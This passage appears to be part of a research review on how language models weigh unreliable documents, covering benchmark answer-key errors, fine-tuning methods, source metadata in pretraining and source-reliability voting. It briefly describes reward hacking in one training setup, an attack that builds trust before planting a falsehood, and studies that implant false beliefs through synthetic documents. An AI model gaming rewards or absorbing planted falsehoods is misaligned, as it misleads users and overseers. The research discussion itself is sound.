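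Even an effect of a few per cent can distort a comparison between models or sources if the false record always comes second. Naphade recommends shuffling the documents, which removes the bias from the average but hides the inconsistency in individual answers. A stricter test would run each pair in both orders and count it as correct only if the model judges both versions correctly each time. For the discharge note, the model would need four right answers instead of two.

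Testers should also vary the number of documents separately from the number of independent sources. In one of Naphade's experiments, all the documents opposed the model's first answer. Llama changed its answer in 62.9% of cases when the documents were distinct, and in 69.8% when they were rewordings of a single document. This extends Schuster and colleagues' finding about exact copies, so deleting identical text wouldn't be enough. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which may have been clearer than the raw web text. Some of that text was very poor evidence, such as a "document" against the economic benefits of diamond mining that was just a reference to a journal article.

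Asking a model which record influenced its answer is no substitute for such tests. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one whose removal most changed Llama's answer. Llama had named that document in only 26% of cases.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores are valid only if the answer key is right. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the details for the test's answer key, and scripts had done the arithmetic.

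Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each answer five times, with access to web search. In 279 of the 1,047 test questions (26.6%), at least four of the five checks found a likely error. One answer seemed to use a haemoglobin value instead of albumin, and another came from a script that counted the same finding twice. Some questions had no valid answer. For example, one applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

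The researchers then had Gemini recalculate the answers without seeing the original ones. By this check, at least 27.3% of the original answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. This is close to 26.6%, but Gemini produced both figures and could have made the same mistakes twice, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

As a more independent check, doctors calculated the scores for 50 of the most disputed questions. Their results matched Gemini's new answers in 37 cases and the original key in 10. The new key is therefore much better on these questions but still often wrong. Because the original key was sometimes right where the two disagreed, "at least 27.3%" is a little too strong.

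The faulty answer key lowered good models' scores. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. Some of that gain could come from mistakes the models share with Gemini, but the doctors' results suggest most of it is real.

Errors in the answer key distort scores even more in paired tests, because one wrong label spoils the whole pair. If 5% of the notes are mislabeled at random, about 10% of pairs contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect model would have a BCR of about 90%. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent failures comes from errors in the key. When Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the cases in which ConflictScore's labels differed from the benchmark's, they attributed 28 to errors in the benchmark.

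Developers who train a model on a bad answer key also teach it wrong answers. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3 8B the same way, except that they rewarded one for matching the original MedCalc-Bench answers and the other for matching the new ones. Before training, both scored 28% on the 50 questions that the doctors answered. Training raised the first copy's score to about 38% and the second's to about 52%.

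## Fine-tuning models to discount unreliable documents

To train a model to discount unreliable records, a developer has to decide how the model should behave, then find training data and a reward that teach that behavior.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Tool output and quoted text have "No Authority", so a model should ignore any instruction it finds there unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. This rule addresses prompt injection but not false claims in the tool output or quoted text.

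OpenAI has since revised the text. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A doctor's question that assumes a wrong chart entry is correct contains such a premise. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a larger revision in October 2026, organised around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also describes a new subsection called "consider context carefully". It covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people want, not whether a document is true. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them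 similar in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment than on rules. Most of it describes considerations for Claude to weigh, and Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out sensible rules itself. Anthropic may also give Claude supplementary guidelines on specific matters, such as medical advice and tool integrations.

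A model has to learn from examples how much less to trust a clerk's allergy entry than an allergist's, because general principles don't specify the difference. What it learns depends heavily on how the developer scores those examples.

### How a reward can teach blanket scepticism

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 questions, each with one document that contains the only available answer. The document is sound in 80 cases and corrupted in 20. For each question, the model either uses the document or rejects it and replies that it can't answer.

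*Two-sided scoring* gives the model a point for each sound document it uses and each corrupted one it rejects. *Errors-only scoring* gives it points only for the corrupted documents it rejects. The imperfect detector in the table uses 72 of the 80 sound documents and rejects 15 of the 20 corrupted ones.

| Behaviour | Two-sided scoring | Errors-only scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the document | 80 | 0 |
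| Always rejects it | 20 | 20 |
| Imperfect detector | 87 | 15 |
| Perfect discernment | 100 | 20 |

A model scored only on whether it catches errors learns to reject everything. Doing so scores as well as perfect discernment and better than a detector that misses some errors, and it is much easier to learn. A developer could accidentally create this incentive by training only on corrupted documents.

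Two-sided scoring can instead make a model too trusting. If 80 of 100 documents are reliable, a model early in training might handle 75% of each kind correctly and score 60 + 15 = 75 points. It would score 80 by trusting every document, so training may push it towards doing that.

The developer can fix this by counting each corrupted document four times. Always using the document and always rejecting it then score 80 points each, while the beginner scores 60 + 60 = 120. But the model also learns to act as if half of all documents were corrupted. If some warning sign were twice as common in corrupted documents as in sound ones, the model would learn to reject every document with that sign, even though two-thirds of them are sound in the original mix.

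### Labelling each document

One kind of training gives the model a credibility label for each document and teaches it to use the label. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, call this credibility-aware generation. They built about 15,000 training examples from existing collections of questions, reading exercises and dialogues:

1. Search software scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and the researchers converted the scores into labels of high, medium or low.
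2. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. It needed the correct answer because it made little use of the labels on its own.
3. They fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce these explanations.

The training minimised

loss = −Σ log P(next token | question, labelled documents, explanation so far)

which is the ordinary objective for fine-tuning. Only the data is new.

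The labels in training measured nothing but relevance. For the tests, Pan and colleagues also took account of each document's age and source, using a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

credibility = min(max(relevance − ⌊age / threshold⌋, 1), source reliability)

The half-brackets mean rounding down. With a threshold of one year, for example, a highly relevant article that is 14 months old drops from 3 to 2. Its label is medium if it comes from a reliable site, but an unreliable site makes the label low regardless of relevance.

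The next table gives the share of correct answers on two sets of news questions. Three-quarters of the articles in the first set were fake, and 80% of those in the second were outdated or irrelevant.

| Questions and model | No labels | Labels, no training | Labels and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news, Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Fake news, Mistral 7B | 20.4% | 31.5% | 61.3% |
| Outdated news, Llama 2 7B | 43.3% | 48.6% | 82.6% |
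| Outdated news, Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 67.9% | 83.5% |

The models never saw labels based on age or source during training, so they must have learned something general about what a credibility label means.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. As a control, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same questions without the labels or explanations. Given labels at test time, this model scored 38.3% on the fake news and 58.9% on the outdated news. Training on labels and explanations therefore added about 24 points on the outdated news, but only 6 on the fake news. The scoring method also counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it, which could favour a model whose explanations mention several possible answers.

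The labels were also much better than real ones would be. Language models wrote the fake articles, and the researchers labeled every one as coming from an unreliable source, so a model could largely tell from the labels which articles were fake. With that much help, 44% or even 61% is a low score on four-option questions.

If the labels are accurate, software could delete the documents marked as having low reliability. Pan and colleagues argue that real labels are imprecise, so deletion would lose useful information. They found that their trained 7-billion-parameter model beat other models that read only the remaining documents. But those models hadn't had the same training, so the comparison doesn't show whether keeping the documents helped. In most of the tests, at least half of the documents were distractors or fakes, so it is also unclear how much accuracy the method would lose on a mostly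 reliable collection.

When the model is used, somebody has to supply the labels. A hospital's software could derive them from the account that made each entry. The open web has no equivalent, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that assessing credibility remains a weak point of their approach. *CrEst* (2025) avoids manual labelling by estimating each document's credibility from how closely it agrees with the others. However, this method would also rate an error as credible if many pages had copied it.

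Training a model to follow credibility labels also makes false labels more harmful. An untrained model hardly reacts to the words "high credibility", but a trained one would be easier to fool, because someone could type those words at the top of a false page. The software that adds the labels would have to remove any that were already in the text.

### Training on corrupted documents

A model can also learn without labels, from examples in which following the document leads to a wrong answer. Early work on this approach mostly dealt with irrelevant documents, which are easier to ignore than false ones. Pan and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Yoran, Wolfson and others that mixed irrelevant documents into the training examples.

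Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, train models on false documents with the TRACE method, which produces training data through a debate between three models. The model in training first answers a question without any passage, which gives an estimate of its learned knowledge. It then answers with a passage, and a stronger model criticises the answer. A third model decides when to end the debate, which lasts at most five rounds.

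Suppose the passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model might answer "Paris" without the passage, switch to "Rome" when given it, and return to "Paris" after the criticism. TRACE saves "Paris" as the right answer and "Rome" as a wrong candidate, and records that the model's learned knowledge was right and the passage wrong. In other examples, the passage is right and the model's first answer is wrong, or both are right, so the model is trained to trust passages as well as doubt them. The researchers use the debate only to build the training data, so the finished model answers on its own.

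Leaving out several weights, the main objective is

loss = −log P(right answer) − λ log(1 − P(wrong candidate))

averaged over the tokens in each answer. Ordinary fine-tuning has only the first term, which raises the probability of the right answer. The second term pushes down the specific wrong answer that tempted the model. If the model gives "Rome" a probability of 90%, this term contributes 2.3λ to the loss, and at 10% it contributes only 0.1λ.

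Huang, Sun and colleagues noticed that models trained this way often stopped too soon, answering "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States". They added two more terms, one giving extra weight to an answer's later words and one penalising stopping early.

They tested the method on ConFiQA, the benchmark of altered passages that ProbeRAG also used. ProbeRAG rewarded answers that agreed with the passage, but here the original fact counts as correct. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged across the benchmark's three sets of questions.

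| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, sound | Qwen2.5 7B, false | Llama 3.1 8B, sound | Llama 3.1 8B, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no passage | 28% | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| Passage, no training | 69% | 11% | 68% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 75% | 23% | 75% | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning for right answers | 78% | 24% | 80% | 39% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77% | 37% | 78% | 47% |
| TRACE | 90% | 41% | 89% | 46% |

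Knowledgeable-R1 is a reinforcement learning method that strengthens a model's use of its learned knowledge. With Llama, it matched TRACE on false passages but did much worse on sound ones. All four kinds of training improved both models' results on both false and sound passages, so none of them simply taught the models to reject passages.

With false passages, TRACE's models answered more questions correctly than the untrained models did with no passage at all. Ignoring a false passage should, at best, leave a model with what it already knew. The extra correct answers seem to come partly from the true parts of the passages. The gain is 22 or 23 points on the set where only one step in a chain of evidence is false, 13 to 16 where several steps are false, and 2 to 5 on questions about a single fact. Training the models to give complete answers probably helped too, since the longer answers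 are easier to cut short. The headline figures seem to measure how well the models ignore false information, but they may also reflect the separate, valuable skill of using the true parts of a partly false document.

The debate contributed little to the improvement, though it is a prominent part of the method. When Huang, Sun and colleagues replaced the debate with the model's own answers with and without the passage, Qwen's average on false passages fell from 41% to 39%, still far above the 23% from ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the terms for complete answers lowered the average to 38%. Most of the improvement must come from other parts of the method, most likely the penalty on wrong candidates.

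TRACE did best on passages that contradicted themselves, where it raised Qwen's accuracy from 60% to 91% and Llama's from 61% to 93%. It did less well when a few useful passages were mixed with irrelevant ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one such set, Llama scored 39% with TRACE and 45% with Knowledgeable-R1. The paper doesn't make clear whether the models trained on examples from each collection, so the results are poor evidence that the gains carry over to new kinds of error. The false passages mostly swap one fact for another, so there is little reason to expect that training on them would teach a model to check for impossible statistics, something OLMo failed to learn to do in its own training.

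### Rewarding the better argument

Preference training adjusts a model towards the better of two responses to the same prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it in *To Trust or Not to Trust?* to teach what they call situated faithfulness, or giving the right answer whether the document is right or wrong. They measured this by averaging the model's accuracy with true passages and its accuracy with false ones.

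The model writes both the preferred and the rejected response. If its own answer to a question is wrong, the researchers give it a correct passage and ask it to argue that the passage is right. That argument becomes the preferred response. They then falsely tell the model that the passage is wrong and its own answer is right, and the argument it writes becomes the rejected response. If the model's own answer is right, they use a false passage, and the argument against the passage becomes the preferred response.

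The method builds on direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

P₀ is the probability before training, β sets how strongly training responds, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred argument becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original model. An added term keeps the preferred argument likely in absolute terms.

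One question asks which city had Richard Daley as its mayor for 21 years. Before training, Llama 3 8B listed the years Daley served in Chicago but then chose Philadelphia, because a false passage described his time there in detail. After training, it chose Chicago and wrote that the passage was meant to deceive the reader.

The next table gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy over six sets of questions. Without any passage, the model got 47% right.

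| Set-up | Sound passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the passage | 92% | 10% |
| Prompt to compare the passage with its own answer | 80% | 27% |
| The same prompt after preference training | 82% | 42% |

With the same prompt, training improved accuracy on both sound and false passages, so it made the model more discerning. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the new prompt and training together lost 9 points on sound passages and gained 32 on false ones. The method therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 23% of the passages are false. In the mix from the reward example, 80 sound documents and 20 corrupted ones, the ordinary prompt would score 75.5% and the trained model 74.4%. The average of the two accuracies obscures this tradeoff, as the overall score did for intent-guided decoding.

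On sound passages, accuracy fell most on FreshQA, from 91% to 70%. FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time. A model that has learned to keep its own answers will sometimes keep an outdated one, as Gemini 3 did when it did not accept the date.

The training examples also allow a shortcut. The preferred argument sides with the passage when the model's own answer is wrong and against it when that answer is right, so the model can learn to pick the right side from its confidence in its own answer alone, without checking the passage for anything suspicious. This works for a question about the mayor of Chicago but not for one about a patient's allergy, because the model has no learned knowledge of the patient. A model trained this way may well accept whatever is in the chart. TRACE has a similar gap because it discards every example in which neither the passage nor the model's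 own knowledge supports the right answer. Those are the cases where the model should learn to answer "I don't know."

Huang, Chen and colleagues report gains both on question sets used in training and on new ones. Stronger models needed less help. Prompting alone raised GPT-4o's average of the two accuracies from 54% to 78%, so a larger model could already do some of what a small model learned from fine-tuning in 2024.

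### Rewarding trust in a source with a good history

A model that can't check a claim can still use the source's track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with other AI models, called peers, as the sources. The model being trained received the peers' answers to a new question, along with five earlier questions and each peer's answers to them. It had to work out for itself which earlier answers were right.

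The researchers started with two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and rewarded the model only for its final answer. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 57% to 86.5% when it could read the peers' reasoning. They then reversed the roles in the test, so that the peer with the bad history gave the right answer. Accuracy fell only to 81%, though a model that relied on history should have failed badly. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 49%, below the 65% the same model reached when trained to answer alone.

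Zhou and colleagues see the 81% as a fault, because the model had learned almost nothing from the peers' histories. It is also partly a strength, since the model recognised good reasoning from a peer that had always been wrong before, and a reader who can check the content needs the history less.

Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only the earlier questions and answers, describes each peer's reliability and names the best peer. It earns a reward of 1 if it names the right one and 0 otherwise. It then sees its own description, the new question and the peers' new answers, and earns a reward for answering correctly. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 100% when the model saw the peers' reasoning, and from 73% to 81% when it saw only their answers.

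Separating the steps was essential. When the researchers added the reward for naming the best peer without splitting the task, answers-only accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. The model could see the new answers while naming a peer, so it relied on clues in them instead of the history. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without learning what the reward was meant to teach.

On harder questions with four peers, three of which gave answers with planted errors, the gains varied more. Qwen3 4B scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, up from 79% for a version trained without the histories. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its score rose from 62.5% to 70%, but this is a gain of only three questions out of 40. Qwen3 8B scored 52.5% on GPQA both with the method and without any peers.

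A model that relies on a source's history can be misled when a reliable source becomes unreliable. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the roles again for models using the two-step method, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. They acknowledge that a once-reliable peer may fail or be compromised. An attacker could exploit this by giving accurate answers until the model trusts them, then giving one false answer to an important question.

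The reward makes this more likely because it depends only on identifying the best peer. Guan's village experiment suggests that models are already better at identifying the better source than at deciding how much weight it deserves. A developer could instead ask the model for the probability that each peer's next answer is right, and penalise the squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). For a peer that is right 90% of the time, the average penalty is 0.10 for stating 100% and 0.09 for stating 90%. This small difference rewards the model for leaving some room for doubt about its best source.

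## Source labels in pretraining

A model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, before any fine-tuning, and developers usually give it the text of each document at that stage without the web address, author or date. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out that people take the source into account when they read, while a model trained this way treats a meme about Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him as equivalent.

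The wording of a document gives some clues to its source, but often not enough. Suppose three forum pages claim that a rash after an antibiotic always means an allergy, one medical journal page says it often doesn't, and nothing else in the text shows which page is which. To predict these pages well, a model should give the forum's version a probability of 75%, however much more reliable the journal is. If every page starts with its source, the model can give the forum's version 100% after the forum's label and 0% after the journal's. But the labels don't determine which claim the model should repeat when a user asks about rashes without giving a label.

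What the model learns also depends on where the label goes:

label first: loss = −log P(document | label)

label last: loss = −log P(document) − log P(label | document)

A model trained with the source label before each document learns what each source tends to write, while putting the label after the document teaches it to identify the source from the text. Neither loss has a term for whether the document is true.

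### Naming the source of a learned fact

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to cite the document it had learned a fact from without running a search. They built 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people, with each fact in only one document. Every document had an identifier made from its subjects' surnames, such as bro-goo-aus-joh.

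They continued pretraining TinyLlama, an open-weight model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with the correct identifier after each answer. The test questions covered the other half, so the model had to recall identifiers it had seen only in pretraining.

Putting the identifier once at the start or end of a document worked poorly. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but in the test it must predict it from only a question and a one-fact answer. Putting the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time. However, repeating the identifiers added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting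 ordinary English. Another version, which also worked reasonably well, put the identifier only once, at the end, and had the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

Repeating the label was not enough for real documents. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and some newly invented documents, with titles as identifiers. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5 7B's citations that were correct on three of the paper's question sets.

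| Training | Wikipedia | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No titles | 20.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title at the end | 24.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 20.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Active indexing | 30.9% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

The Wikipedia figures are high even without titles because an article's title is often the name of its subject, which a model can guess. In active indexing, language models write extra training questions from the documents. Some questions name a title and ask what the document says, and others need an answer that draws on several documents and cites them. The method added about seven times as much text as was in the original documents.

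Repeating the labelled documents more often raised the model's accuracy at naming the right title for a complete document from 27% to 75%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. It had memorised which label followed which text without linking the label to the facts.

When a model can name its source, the user can check that source. *Cite Pretrain* and the earlier experiment don't test whether the model trusts a fact less when the source is poor. A document that supports a claim may also not be the one the model learned it from. The two were the same in Khalifa and colleagues' invented collection, but on the real web a common claim appears on thousands of pages.

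### Web addresses in front of documents

For the first 90% of pretraining, Gao and colleagues placed a line with the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document and computed the loss only on the document's own text. They used plain documents for the last 10% so that the model would also work without addresses. This step was necessary because a model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

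With both steps, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, hence the claim that the method saves 33% of the data. When both models trained on the same amount of data, the one using the method scored one point higher. That comparison rests on a single training run of each, but similar gains appeared with other model sizes and other collections of text.

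To test whether the model had learned which sites to trust, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, and the average stayed at 56.7%. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. They conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping similar documents, and they leave open whether the model learns anything about the quality of each group. The random-string result doesn't settle that question, because the model could still learn to associate a meaningless string with the quality of the documents that follow it.

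Adding a web address to the prompt also changed the finished model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The trivia site may have helped because its pages resemble quiz questions, rather than because the model judged it reliable. The model has learned to write what would probably follow an address, so the address of a site known for health hoaxes should make it produce hoaxes more readily rather than doubt them.

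Later experiments only partly confirmed the benefit. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. A model trained with the full web address before each document needed 40% less data to match one trained without addresses. This advantage depended on including five worked examples in the prompt (47.8% against 46.7%) and nearly vanished without them (46.9% against 46.7%). Their replication of Gao and colleagues' two-step method did no better than ordinary training, perhaps because they used different data and a different scoring system.

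*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in artificial text generated from grammar rules. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short prompt, and about equal with a long one. A model that always has a label gets less practice at inferring the kind of document from the text itself. That could make it worse at judging a two-line chart entry with no author.

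Quality labels seem closer to what a careful reader needs. In the experiment by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, these labels made no clear difference, and combining them with web addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit. But those quality scores had only three levels. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) kept the first decimal place in *Beyond URLs*, quality scores saved as much training data as web addresses did, though using both together added nothing by the end of training. The scores came from a classifier that rates how educational a page is, so a clear, well-organised page that gives a wrong dose could still score highly.

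### Storing facts from a good source

The strongest effect of a source label appeared in an experiment on how much information a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits they stored. When each person's facts appeared 100 times in training, the best models stored at least 1 bit per parameter.

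Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed in junk, so that useful biographies made up only an eighth of the text. The junk was also biographies, but from a pool of 100 million people, so large that most of them never appeared and the model couldn't learn them. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, yet the amount the model stored about them fell by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special token, it fell by only a factor of 2. When each fact appeared 300 times, the token removed the loss entirely.

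The model had to learn for itself that text following the token was worth memorising, because nothing in the training identified the token as a mark of quality. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that adding domain names to all pretraining text would let models detect which sites are rich in knowledge and learn more from them.

That inference goes further than the experiment, because the junk was useless to the model only because it was too rare to learn, not because it was false. The useful facts recurred. A website that repeats the same false claim on hundreds of pages would count as useful by that standard. The experiment therefore shows that a label can direct a model towards what it can learn, which includes consistent falsehoods.

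### Learning which tag to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing reliability by making one source contradict the rest of the training data. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open-weight model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages on facts about 4,000 famous people.

Each person had a random string as an alias. Some training texts were definitions, which consisted of one of two tags, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions and answers that used the alias instead of the name, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". The tags were also random strings, so the model could learn what they meant only from the training texts.

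1. In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag matched the questions and answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag didn't. If one of them linked the alias abc to Socrates, the answers about abc described somebody else.
2. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, half of the main comparison with each tag. There were no questions, so nothing but the tag indicated which definitions to believe.
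3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted the answers that fitted the definitions.

The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text. The model predicted the definitions themselves practically equally well with either tag, so the difference was in how it used them afterwards.

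The effect depended on how well the tag predicted reliability. When each tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. At 95%, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence, and absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag. A model can thus absorb the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always right, even when other training documents contradict them.

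One proposed explanation involves gradients, the adjustments that each training text makes to the model's parameters. After the first stage, adjustments from definitions with the reliable tag aligned more closely with adjustments from the matching questions and answers. Learning such a definition therefore also moved the model towards the right answers. The researchers think this is part of the mechanism but don't know what causes the alignment.

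The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias. In the main version of the experiment, the probes couldn't recover which tag the alias's definition had. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing. But if it is missing, the model discounted the source during training without keeping a record of it, so it couldn't revise its beliefs if someone later discovered that the source was unreliable. Source-aware training aims to preserve the link between what a model learns and where it learned it.

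### False documents with credible authors

The tags in that experiment were artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that they used only toy data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested more natural signs of credibility while studying how to make a model believe something false. For each false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that assumed the claim was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and ordinary web text.

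The training often worked well enough that the model used the false claims in related tasks and defended them in arguments, though claims that contradicted basic science were easier to dislodge. Slocum and colleagues then rewrote the documents in four ways. One version attributed the content to well-known people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. These three changes made no real difference to belief. The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, which lowered belief on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that used technical language, and the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so reduced credibility may not have been the cause. Making the documents more consistent with the false story and more direct in stating it had much larger effects.

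Slocum and colleagues' result seems to conflict with implicit meta-learning, but the two experiments gave the model different evidence about sources. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the training data showed how reliable each tag was, and one tag consistently marked false information. Slocum and colleagues didn't attribute any version of their documents to a source with a bad record. They found that a famous name adds little to a false document's influence on the model, but they didn't test whether a notoriously unreliable source would reduce that influence.

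The number of documents could also hide an effect of the source. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. If a reader treated 2,000 documents as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, the combined ratio would be over 400 million. Models don't do this calculation, but it shows why discounting each author a little would achieve almost nothing against a large, consistent set of falsehoods. To resist them, the reader would have to notice that the documents share an origin.

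### From training text to a new record

The discussion so far concerns what a model learns from documents during training. A patient's chart appears only in the prompt, and reading a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt, the model used them in the ordinary way, and implicit meta-learning did not occur.

A label used in training can later affect how a model treats a new claim in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false claims. Each document came after a tag containing its claim and was written as if the claim were true. The researchers wanted a single model that would believe anything in the tag, so they could test how it behaves when it is wrong about its situation.

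They then put new false claims in the tag and counted how often the model acted on a claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The original model sometimes went along with a claim, but it nearly always attributed it to the prompt. So part of the increase comes from the trained model no longer naming its source, which would be a serious fault in a model that summarises medical records.

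Teaching a model to believe what is in the tag may make it less sceptical in general. Sutradhar and Roger used a method that translates a model's activations into words, and measured how often words like "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words almost disappeared for false claims in the tag, and also became less common for false claims elsewhere in the system prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger trained the model to believe documents with a particular label, but did not train it to doubt any. To teach it both, a developer could put a second label on documents that other training texts refute, then test whether the model discounts a new claim with the second label and still trusts one with the first. Even if this worked, it would help only with labels that are the same as, or similar to, those in the training data. Allergy entries from a new clinic, for example, would have no familiar label and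 no track record.

When a source is unfamiliar, a model has to judge its reliability from evidence in the context, and ordinary models use such evidence imperfectly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models follow a source more often as its stated past accuracy rises. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model still moved towards the answer of a predictor that the prompt described as 0% reliable, when they should have ruled that answer out.

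## Scoring sources before the model reads them

Software can also estimate how reliable each source is before the model answers, then remove the worst records, move them down the list or label them. It needs its own way to make that estimate, usually without known correct answers to check against.

### Voting in rounds

The problem is circular. Anyone who knew the right answers could rate the sources, and anyone who knew the good sources could pick out the right answers. The usual solution starts with a guess and improves both in turn:

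1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the largest total.
3. Calculate how often each source agreed with the chosen answers, leaving out questions it didn't answer.
4. Turn that agreement rate into a new weight, and repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing.

One common way to turn the agreement rate w into a weight is

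v = Nw − 1

where N is the number of sources. A source that agrees only 1/N of the time, about what a random pick among N answers would achieve, gets no weight.

The example below comes from Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a 2009 database paper. Five sources list the employers of five researchers. S1 is right about all five researchers, S2 about three and S3 about two. S4 and S5 copied S3, and S5 made one more mistake.

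| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| S2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| S3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| S4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| S5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

With only the first three sources, the first vote gives the right answer for everyone except Carey, where there is a three-way tie. For the other four people, S1 agrees with the result in all four cases, S2 in three and S3 in two, so their new weights are 2, 1.25 and 0.5. In the second vote, S1's greater weight breaks the tie in favour of UCI, and all five answers are right. The agreement rates become 100%, 60% and 40%, which are the sources' true accuracies, and further rounds change nothing.

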